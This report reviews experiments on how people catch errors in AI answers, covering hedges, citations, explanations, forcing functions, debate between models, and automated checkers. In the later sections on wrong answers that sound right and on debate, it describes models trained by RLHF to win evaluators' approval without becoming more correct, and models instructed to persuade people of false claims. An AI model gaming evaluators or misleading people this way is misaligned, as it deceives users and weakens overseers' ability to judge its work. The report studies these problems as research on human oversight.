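A model can also express doubt in words, and small changes in wording can greatly change how many people rely on the answer. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on one that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% on one that began "I am certain it's". These phrases help people find errors only if the model uses the doubtful ones more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

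*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment with medical questions that Yazan and colleagues summarize. It tested hedges that gave no information about whether a reply was right. The 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions and could look up anything they liked. Most also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions. For one group, half of the replies, chosen at random, opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". Another group got impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

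Participants were right 64% of the time when no reply had a hedge, 73% with first-person hedges and 68% with impersonal ones, though the improvement from 64% to 68% could be due to chance. People with no AI were right 74% of the time, partly because this AI was often wrong.

The researchers also estimated accuracy separately for right and wrong replies. The table converts their estimates into rejection rates and adds d′.

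| Reply | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 33% | 12% | 0.8 |
| First-person group, reply without a hedge | 44% | 8% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, reply with a hedge | 52% | 11% | 1.3 |
| Impersonal group, reply without a hedge | 33% | 5% | 1.2 |
| Impersonal group, reply with a hedge | 48% | 17% | 0.9 |

Within the first-person group, a hedge made people more suspicious of correct and incorrect answers alike. They rejected both more often, and their ability to tell them apart (d′) was almost unchanged. Because the hedges were placed at random, they could have improved people's judgement only by making them check. People did report searching the web more often after a hedge (34% of the time, compared with 23% otherwise), but the extra searching had no visible effect on d′.

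The first-person group also did better than the group that saw no hedges, even on replies without hedges. Seeing occasional hedges may have made people more careful throughout. This comparison is tentative because the researchers treated the split between right and wrong replies as exploratory and estimated the groups' rates with separate statistical models.

Hedges should work better when they are placed on wrong answers than when they are placed at random. But if people responded as they did in this experiment, the detection rate would be only 52% even with a first-person hedge on every wrong answer and no right one. People would probably learn to pay more attention to such a reliable warning. The hedges in this experiment also opened full replies with explanations and citations. These may have reassured people, which may be why the effect was so much weaker than the figures in *Relying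 on the Unreliable* would suggest.

Participants who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the system at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for those who saw none. Impersonal hedges caused no such drop. This gives companies that want to keep their users a reason to choose impersonal hedges, even though they seem to protect users less.

### Links that few people open

Links let people check an answer, but they also make it look well supported. In Li and Aral's experiment, adding references and links raised trust in AI answers about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also found that citations significantly increased trust in a chatbot's answers.

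This suggests that the trust came more from the presence of links than from what they led to. It doesn't prove that the people who trusted answers with bad links had missed an error, because an answer can be true even if its link is broken. The increase was clear for only three of the nine questions, including whether AI will replace jobs. Links also led people to click more and spend more time on the answers, so they encouraged some inspection.

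A different layout might encourage more checking. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) compared five layouts in a study where 394 people used a chatbot to research a controversial subject, such as universal health care, and wrote a short essay.

| Layout | Where details of the sources appeared | Hovers over sources per person | Clicks on sources per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sources | Nowhere | None | None |
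| Collapsible list | Behind a button at the start of the reply | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| Hover card | In a box that opened over each citation | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| Footer | In a list below the reply | 26.7 | Between 0.32 and 0.85 |
| Sidebar | Beside the sentences that cited them | 24.0 | Between 0.32 and 0.85 |

People hovered far more in layouts that kept the details in view, but a cursor can cross a visible card while someone scrolls, so hovering doesn't prove that they read it. In every layout, people averaged less than one click each, and they clicked least with hover cards, which offered a quick preview of each source.

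Only the sidebar layout changed people's agreement with the topic's claims more than showing no sources did. He and Liu suggest that showing citations beside the text may make it more persuasive, which would be a drawback whenever the text is wrong. This was one of many comparisons, so the result may be due to chance. The experiment also had no planted errors, so it can't show which layout helps people catch them.

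For *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 experts and watched them put technical questions from their own fields and questions from public debates to Google and to one of three AI search tools. The experts opened about one source per question with the AI tools and almost four with Google. Part of that gap is expected, since the AI tools answered directly and displayed only four or five sources.

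All 21 experts complained of citations that didn't support the sentences they were attached to. One found a statement that was true but absent from the cited page. Audits have found the same fault in Google's AI summaries. Ordinary users would probably notice it less often than these experts, who knew their subjects and were thinking aloud for a researcher. Even so, another expert said that "you see a citation, you assume it's a valid source."

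On debate questions, the experts also opened more sources when the question went against their view (1.7 on average) than when it agreed with their view (0.5). If other people behave the same way, a traveller who hopes that melatonin works will check a "no" more carefully than a "yes". Links would then help readers least in finding errors they are already inclined to believe.

### Sources with and without an explanation

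*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to a full test, because it varied both sources and explanations and measured how people responded to right and wrong answers. Its 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three source links, or with both. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

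| Added to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 32% | 27% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 0.10 |

The negative d′ values, calculated from the paper's averages, mean that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones.

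Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong, but did not clearly change how well people told the two apart. Sources did improve people's judgement, and the difference between their effects on right and wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance. People given sources without explanations still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

Adding an explanation to the sources lowered the share of errors people caught from 32% to 23%. It also reduced false alarms, so the best choice depends on how often the system is right. At the rates in the table, adding the explanation would help people get more answers right overall if the system were right more than about 57% of the time.

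Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When people did open one, they rejected 37% of the wrong answers, compared with 24% when they had links but left them closed. They also rejected fewer right answers, 18% compared with 25%. People chose when to click, so part of the difference may come from who clicked and on which questions. The links usually led to accurate pages, even below a wrong answer, unlike many of the websites in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

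Contradictions in an explanation can also help people notice that an answer is wrong. One of Theta's replies said "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had such contradictions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show how often contradictions would lead people to reject right answers.

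Most readers missed these contradictions or accepted the answer anyway, although the replies were short and readers needed no special knowledge to spot the problem. A program that pointed out contradictions might help more than an explanation that leaves readers to find them, but the experiment didn't test this.

Asking the model to defend its answer didn't help much either. Before the main experiment, the same researchers watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. People kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases, partly because they had seen ChatGPT repeat itself, and fell in 8.

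### Thinking before seeing the answer

People may skim an explanation because they have already decided whether they trust the system. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to interrupt this habit with *cognitive forcing functions*, steps that make someone stop and reason when making a decision. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

The 199 participants saw pictures of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, sometimes wrongly. The researchers compared three forcing designs:

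- *Update*: people chose first, then saw the suggestion and could change their choice.
- *On demand*: people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- *Wait*: people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Some of the other participants had no AI, and the rest saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. When the AI was uncertain, some of this second group also saw its confidence as a percentage.

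The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, finding them harder to use and trusting them less.

Forcing people to think may widen differences between them. On average, the designs gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. Buçinca and colleagues checked for this because a design can improve the average result while doing little for the people who most need help.

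People searching for information may find it hard to choose an answer before seeing the AI's. Anyone looking at a picture of a meal can make a reasonable guess about its ingredients, but the traveller may have no idea whether melatonin works and would then have nothing to compare with the reply. The clinicians who diagnosed ear images before seeing an AI's advice had the training to make a diagnosis. Delaying an answer or hiding it behind a button doesn't require prior knowledge, though a user in a hurry could switch to a product that answers immediately.

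### An assistant that asks questions instead

A chatbot can also coach people to check an answer. *Can You Tell Me?* tested one that refused to answer medical questions and asked people how they would judge a source or compare several pages. The study randomly assigned 261 people to a plain list of results, a list with an AI summary above it, or the list and summary with the coaching chatbot alongside. The summary came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was instructed to give the wrong answer whenever someone asked about the treatment in question.

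| | Plain list | Wrong summary | Wrong summary and coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 66% | 43% | 52% |
| Opened at least one result | 85% | 64% | 42% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

The nine-point gain from the coach could easily be due to chance. People with the coach were still 14 points less accurate than those with the plain list. The paper describes the two groups as matching because this difference missed the study's strict threshold for significance, but that doesn't show that coaching cancelled the effect of the wrong summary.

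The coach may have used up time that people would otherwise have spent checking. Conversations with it averaged about three minutes, and most people talked to it before searching. People with the coach were the least likely to open a search result. Those who opened at least one result were right more often than those who opened none (62% against 40%).

Some participants said the questions made them think, while others were annoyed. One complained, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Several asked for an option to get a direct answer, which would have removed the feature the researchers were testing. The researchers never deliberately included a correct summary, so the experiment also can't show whether coaching would have made people reject good answers.

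Brief tips take less effort than a conversation. In *Seek and You Shall Find*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 170 participants short suggestions beside an ordinary list of results, such as adding "systematic review" to a medical query or comparing several pages. People who saw the tips opened about twice as many results (2.6 against 1.3) and made 75% more queries, but they were no more accurate (73.0% against 73.2% without the tips).

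Tips seemed to help on harder questions and hurt on easier ones, but with only about 14 people for each combination of question and format, those differences could be due to chance. The page didn't include an AI answer, so the result doesn't show how tips would affect someone reading a wrong summary.

### Gains and costs

The table gives the main effect of each addition. The experiments used different questions and systems, so a larger number doesn't mean that one addition is better than another.

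| Addition | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on right answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured numbers (Spatharioti and colleagues) | Right choices on the hard pair rose from 26% to 53–58% | No clear change | More queries and time; confident errors escape |
| First-person hedge (Kim and colleagues) | Rejections rose from 44% to 52% | Rejections rose from 8% to 11% | People were less willing to use the system |
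| Impersonal hedge (Kim and colleagues) | Rejections rose from 33% to 48% | Rejections rose from 5% to 17% | More false alarms |
| Sources alone (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) | Rejections rose from 22% to 32% | Rejections fell from 33% to 27% | About 10 to 30 seconds more per question |
| Explanation alone (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) | Rejections fell from 22% to 17% | Rejections fell from 33% to 22% | Higher confidence, even when the answer was wrong |
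| Forced thinking (Buçinca and colleagues) | Less overreliance than with an immediate explanation | Possible resistance to advice that contradicts a first guess | Poor ratings; less benefit for people who dislike effortful thinking |
| Coaching chatbot (*Can You Tell Me?*) | Correct answers rose from 43% to 52%, possibly by chance | Not tested | About three minutes of conversation; fewer people opened results |

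## Can people oversee a system that is usually right or knows more than they do?

Most of the experiments on hedges, links and explanations used a system that was wrong about half the time. People who ask current models everyday questions see errors far less often and may stop looking for them. They also ask questions whose answers they couldn't judge even if they read them carefully. People who have stopped looking for errors need a reason to start again, but better evidence is what they need when they lack the knowledge to judge an answer.

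### Why people miss rare errors

Airport screeners and radiologists also search for something rare among many harmless items. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in the evidence people required, so the published average shift may be too high. There was no clear difference between novices and professionals.

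If people read AI answers in the same way, becoming less suspicious is partly sensible. Suppose a reader with a d′ of 2 judges 1,000 answers, 30 of them wrong. If the reader's threshold for rejecting an answer is midway between the average impressions made by right and wrong answers, the reader misses 5 errors and rejects 154 right answers. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation increases missed errors to 15 but reduces rejected right answers to 22. The higher threshold is better unless missing an error is more than about 13 times as bad as rejecting a right answer.

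People also miss rare targets because they aren't paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to this, based on an experiment with 60 people. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Someone who checks AI summaries between emails is dividing their attention in this way.

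Feedback can strengthen the low-prevalence effect. Caruso's team found a larger shift in people's threshold in experiments where they were told after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. People who use AI seldom get feedback so promptly, so laboratory results may exaggerate how much their threshold shifts. But without feedback, they have less chance to learn that a system is unreliable.

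### How a good record protects a wrong answer

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how far people would follow a model after seeing how often it was right. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always argued against the participant's answer.

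The model won this last argument with 95% of people after giving four right answers, compared with 61% after giving four wrong ones. A good record was no less persuasive when the final claim was false. After four right answers, 23 of 24 people accepted a false claim. The researchers had picked the question each person was least sure about, which made people easier to persuade. But four correct answers are a very short record compared with months of using a chatbot.

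A stated accuracy rate can have a similar effect. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, had 94 people decide whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI that was right about 93% of the time gave advice on most of the pairs. The researchers described this same AI as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy.

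People did better with advice than without it, but they did much worse when the advice was wrong than when it was right. For a typical person and pair of photographs, the paper's estimates imply that people who believed the AI was 95% accurate answered correctly 95% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. For people who believed it was 70% accurate, the figures were 94% and 79%. Stating the lower accuracy helped people catch errors and caused few extra false alarms. But the lower figure was false, so a company that reports its system's accuracy honestly can't get the same benefit by understating it.

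A system could instead describe its accuracy by how often it is wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* compared telling people that an AI was "20% wrong" with telling them it was "80% correct". Participants classified samples of dark and light cells. On the type of sample for which the AI gave wrong advice, they made errors 13% of the time after hearing about its failures, 20% after hearing about its successes and 29% after hearing neither. The wording made no apparent difference when the advice was right. An AI that is wrong a fifth of the time still gives people plenty of practice at spotting errors, so a warning that a more accurate AI is "2% wrong" might have much less effect.

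### Planting errors on purpose

Another way to keep people alert is to make errors more common. Many airports already insert images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage and tell screeners afterwards which weapons were fake. They do this to train screeners and monitor their performance, but it may also help screeners find real threats.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. Some students saw 250 ordinary displays mixed with 50 extra ones that always contained a T and were followed by feedback, which raised the overall share of displays with a T to 25%. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

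A later experiment in the same paper had two kinds of target, and planting helped most with the kind that the researchers planted more often. The planted errors therefore have to resemble the real ones. Planting wrong dates in AI answers might do little to help someone notice a missing drug warning. Planting errors also adds work, and a public chatbot that deliberately gave false answers could do harm before it corrected them, so the method would suit paid reviewers better than a traveller asking about melatonin.

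### Would repeated answers expose rare errors?

A system could also flag a doubtful answer by answering the same question several times and showing any differences. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides data for testing this. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

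The five best models were right on 96 to 98% of single tries, but they averaged only 86% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each. Such a strict test magnifies occasional mistakes. If a model gets a question right on five of six tries, four tries picked at random from the six will all be right only a third of the time.

The table shows how often a user who gets a wrong first answer would still have no right answer after three more tries, calculated from the published rates.

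| Model | Wrong on a single try | Wrong on all of four tries | Share of wrong answers with no right answer in three more tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% | 1.6% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 2.1% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.2% | 2.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 3.0% | 68% |

On average, a right answer would appear beside about 31% of the errors, and a wrong answer beside only 1.4% of the right answers. Someone who rejected the first answer in exactly these cases would have a d′ of about 1.7. Warnings from repetition are therefore fairly reliable, but more than two thirds of errors would come without a right answer beside them, and for the most accurate model almost all of them would.

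Repeating the question might work somewhat better than this, because a model could give different wrong answers. In 40% of the failures that Kelly's team examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, so a user might see "five" and then "six". The paper doesn't report how often repeated wrong answers matched.

A model that gets a question wrong often answers a similar one correctly. When any of the 12 best models failed in a group of four variants, it usually still answered three of them correctly every time. But the variants changed details such as names or layout, which could change the right answer, so users couldn't always compare the replies. Asking a second model may not help either, since models often share errors. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

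The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so these error rates don't apply to everyday use. Still, a model's mistake can be easy for a person to see. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and people typically needed only a minute to answer a question of that kind. A person can count the mugs by looking at the picture, and repeated answers are useful mainly as a reason to check it.

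### Wrong answers that sound right

Checking an answer more carefully doesn't help someone who lacks the knowledge to judge it. Training can make this problem worse if it rewards a model for sounding right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's replies, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback affected models of the time. After the models were trained, evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of their programming answers, but the answers were barely more correct. The share of answers that evaluators misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Models trained on a better measure of correctness misled people far less often, so the problem came from what the training rewarded. These results don't measure how often today's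 models mislead people.

Jones and colleagues ran newer experiments, although they told the model to argue for false answers instead of training it to win approval. In the last conversation of the first experiment, the model persuaded 82% of people when its claim was false and 76% when it was true. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that true claims were more persuasive. Across the experiments, they were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident in their answer. This suggests that people were relying on what they already knew rather than finding flaws in the model's argument.

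When people got no feedback, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. They had no reliable way to learn which model they were using. Even people who got feedback and realized that their model was often wrong couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or trying to mislead them.

Expertise only partly protects people from an AI's mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized simulation of primary care visits, doctors gave the AI's wrong diagnosis as their own in 29 of the 51 consultations where it made a mistake. But doctors who never saw the AI's suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 comparable consultations. The difference could be due to chance, and doctors would probably have made many of the 29 errors without the AI.

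### One adviser or two opponents

People who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge an argument about it. In *debate*, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. Each model can improve its chance of winning by pointing out the other's false claims. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

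Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. As with a chat reply, the judge can ask questions but hears from no opponent.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used skilled human debaters as stand-ins for future AI. Judges answered difficult questions about science-fiction stories that they couldn't read. The debaters could read the stories and show the judge short quotations that the system marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter.

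Judges made mistakes for different reasons in the two settings. The adviser had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the mistakes with a single adviser, while the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation in 46% of the mistakes after a debate. Michael's team therefore expect more skilled debaters to make debate more reliable and more skilled single advisers to be more misleading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 study that supports the prediction about single advisers. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and their accuracy fell as a result.

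Two later studies used AI debaters on real-world questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, and recorded each judge's answer before and after the arguments.

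| Judges and debaters | Questions | Right after debate | Right after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | Stories hidden from the judge | 84% | 74% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | Stories hidden from the judge | No difference from a single adviser | No difference from debate |
| People judging AI (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) | COVID-19 claims | 70% | 60% |
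| People judging Claude Opus 4.5 (Carro and colleagues) | Science and technology | 58%, up from 41% | 49%, down from 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 judging Claude Opus 4.5 (Carro and colleagues) | Science and technology | 79%, down from 85% | 77%, down from 84% |

The human result from Carro's team is weaker than it looks. The people who read a debate started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even guessing again would have raised their average. The percentages imply that 92 people read a debate and 80 had a single adviser. With groups this small, the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

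The debate judges' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right than confidence was in the experiments with wrong snippets and chat replies. Across the debate conditions, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence. Only about 28% of judgments were that confident. Combining several judges' votes also helped, with accuracy rising from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, but a person using a chatbot alone has no other votes to combine.

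Debate seems to help most when the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this situation, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The advantage over a single adviser also disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in the 2023 experiment, possibly because it wasn't yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving.

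All these experiments were designed so that the single adviser was wrong half the time. With a more reliable system, a judge's verdict should carry less weight than the accuracy figures suggest. If a model is right 97% of the time, the odds that a given answer is right are about 32 to 1. If a judge picks the true side in 84% of debates, a verdict against the answer lowers those odds to about 6 to 1. The answer is still probably right, so the user has a reason to investigate it but not to reject it.

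### Letting a machine do the checking

A machine can check every answer without getting bored, and it may be more accurate than the user. Before reading any debate, GPT-5.2 got 85% of Carro's science questions right and Gemini 3 Flash got 93%. People got about half of them right, partly because the researchers had deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs. Even after a debate, the human judges did much worse than either model did without one. On the COVID-19 claims, ordinary AI judges were about as accurate as people after a debate, and those given human-like personas were more accurate.

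But users still have to decide whether to trust the checker. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90%, but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Debate can also fail to correct a checker's false belief. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from one, it was right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% afterwards. Users seldom know which model is doing the checking, let alone whether it makes the same mistake it is supposed to find.

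A second checker doesn't fully solve this. In *Humanity's First Exam*, one model graded answers against a list of correct ones, and a model from another company reviewed the answers that the first had rejected. Only about 3% of the rejected answers might have been right. The review didn't cover accepted answers, so it can't show how many of those were wrong. A checker in a product usually wouldn't have a list of correct answers.

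Checking also changes how often users see errors. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a checker flags 24 of them along with 48 right ones. A third of the flagged answers are wrong, which should keep anyone who reviews them alert. Of the other 928, only 6 are wrong, or about 1 in 155. The checker catches most of the errors, but people are likely to look even less for the remaining ones because they are rarer.

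One response is to keep reviewing some of the cases the AI hasn't flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. If the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions would reach the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, compared with 25 if they kept ordinary review as well. If the AI flagged all of those errors, the numbers would be 21 and 27.

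In this simulation, ordinary review with a weak checker therefore does better than a perfect checker alone. The exact numbers depend on the rates the researchers assumed, but the more general reason is that people reviewing ordinary cases sometimes find kinds of error that a checker has no means of detecting, even if it catches every error it can detect. The equivalent for AI answers would be to investigate a random sample of those the checker passed. This would also give an estimate of how many errors it lets through, provided that someone can establish the right answers independently.

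## Which format suits which task?

An organization that handles thousands of answers can check a random sample, but someone with one question has to decide whether that one answer is worth checking. The format affects how useful a check is likely to be and how much effort it takes.

### When is an answer worth checking?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. Their argument suggests a simple rule. Check an answer when

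p × d × L > c

Here p is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that checking would expose the error, L is the loss from acting on the wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a wrong answer about melatonin would cost the traveller £50, a check takes £1 worth of time, and checking exposes 80% of errors. If the traveller believes that 5% of such answers are wrong, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × £50 = £2 on average, so the traveller should check. If they believe that only 1% are wrong, a check saves 40p on average, which is less than the time is worth. Checking breaks even if they believe that 2.5% are wrong.

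People respond to these quantities. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exits of mazes. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see the AI's route, which was easier to check than the maze was to solve. When the display also marked where the route went through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. However, few real explanations show a mistake as clearly as a route drawn through a wall, and the participants had little to lose by being wrong.

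The rule leaves out two complications. One is that a user can find an error without finding the right answer. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who solve a problem alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. In its equations, a user who detects a wrong answer still has to solve the problem. If the traveller needs a right answer and could find one only half the time, the £2 benefit falls to £1 and checking only breaks even.

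Checking can also persuade people to abandon a right answer. If this happens with 5% of right answers, and each mistake also costs £50, the traveller loses an average of £2.38 from false alarms and gains £2 from caught errors, so checking is harmful even if it's free.

### The trouble with estimating p

Suppose 5 of every 100 answers are wrong but the traveller believes only 1 is. The traveller checks nothing and loses £250. Checking all 100 would cost £100 and miss one error, for a total loss of £150.

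The traveller may never discover this, because people who don't check rarely learn which answers were wrong. Biswas builds this into the simulation by giving users accurate feedback when they check and overly favourable feedback when they don't. When simulated users could also see others accepting answers unchecked, average overreliance rose from about 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That result depends on the assumption that people find unchecked use more attractive when others do it, and the simulation contains no human data.

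Occasional checks would help, but an individual can't make enough of them. To be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of answers are wrong, the traveller would need about 120 checks in a row without finding an error, even if every check were perfect. Companies could instead publish error rates for different kinds of question. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people catch errors in three tasks.

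Without such information, people seem to rely on their general attitude to chatbots. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people were somewhat more likely to open an ordinary web page when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. The odds rose by about half for each standard deviation increase in perceived difficulty. Trust in chatbots mattered far more, and the odds fell by a factor of about 15 for each standard deviation increase in trust.

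### What the format changes

The format doesn't change the loss from a wrong answer, but it can change the other three quantities.

| Format | Believed chance of error (p) | Chance that checking exposes it (d) | Cost of checking (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | Rises when extracts conflict | Depends on how many listed pages are right | Seconds to read another extract |
| Featured snippet or AI summary | Often low, because people find the top answer credible | Same as for the list, if the user reads on | Seconds, though few people open a source |
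| Chat reply | Often low, because wrong replies sound reasonable | High for an invented figure, low for a mistake that websites repeat | Opening a link or starting a new search |
| Spoken reply | Often low, because listeners miss some errors that readers notice | Low from memory alone | Getting to a screen |
| Set of options | Rises when options conflict | Low if every option is wrong | Time to compare the options |

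A high p isn't enough if websites repeat the same errors, as they did in Yazan's experiment. When d is close to zero, even an effortless check will catch few errors.

Additions to an answer also affect different parts of the rule. Links lower c, and colouring doubtful figures raises p for some answers. A general warning raises p for all of them, which can waste a lot of effort. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, with the same £50 loss, £1 check and 80% chance of exposing an error. A warning that persuades someone to check everything costs £1,000 in checks and prevents £400 of losses, so it leaves them £600 worse off. Marks on 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 99 of the 990 right ones catch fewer errors, but they lead to £105 of checks and prevent £240 of losses, a net saving of £135.

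### One answer or a list?

A designer must choose a format before knowing which answers will be wrong. The car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, which compared a GPT-3.5 tool with a search engine, gives enough figures to work through that choice.

Let e be the share of questions on which the model tends to err, as it did on the hard pair of cars. With the experiment's accuracy rates for easy and hard pairs, average accuracy is

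with the model: 0.953(1 − e) + 0.47e = 0.953 − 0.483e

with search: 0.923(1 − e) + 0.93e = 0.923 + 0.007e

People make more right choices with the model than with search when the model's error rate, e, is below about 6%. Above that rate, they do better with search.

This threshold is uncertain because it depends on the model's three-point advantage on easy pairs, which could be due to chance (p = 0.33). The threshold would be about 2% if the true advantage were one point and about 10% if it were five. If there were no advantage, search would be more accurate if any of the questions were hard.

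In that last case, the model's only benefit is speed. It saved people about 1.8 minutes per decision, which is worth 45p at £15 an hour. Each hard question lowers the chance of a right choice by 46 percentage points, so the average loss per decision is 0.46 × e × L. The model is worth using only if this is less than 45p.

| Loss from a wrong choice | Largest share of hard questions at which the model is worth using |
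|---|---|
| £1 | 98% |
| £5 | 20% |
| £50 | 2% |
| £1,000 | 0.1% |

Almost any model will do for trivial decisions, but when a decision involves £1,000, one hard question in a thousand is enough to cancel out the time saved. Designers should replace these accuracy figures with measurements from a current product, but the calculation stays the same.

A product can choose a format for each question. Suppose it recognized 60% of hard questions in advance, mistook 10% of easy ones for hard, and showed a ranked list whenever it judged a question hard. If 6% of questions were hard, people would be right 93.8% of the time, compared with about 92.4% if they always had the model or always had search. The average decision would take about 1.8 minutes, only slightly longer than with the model alone. If the formats are really equally accurate on easy questions, the mixture would still recover 60% of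 the accuracy the model loses on hard ones.

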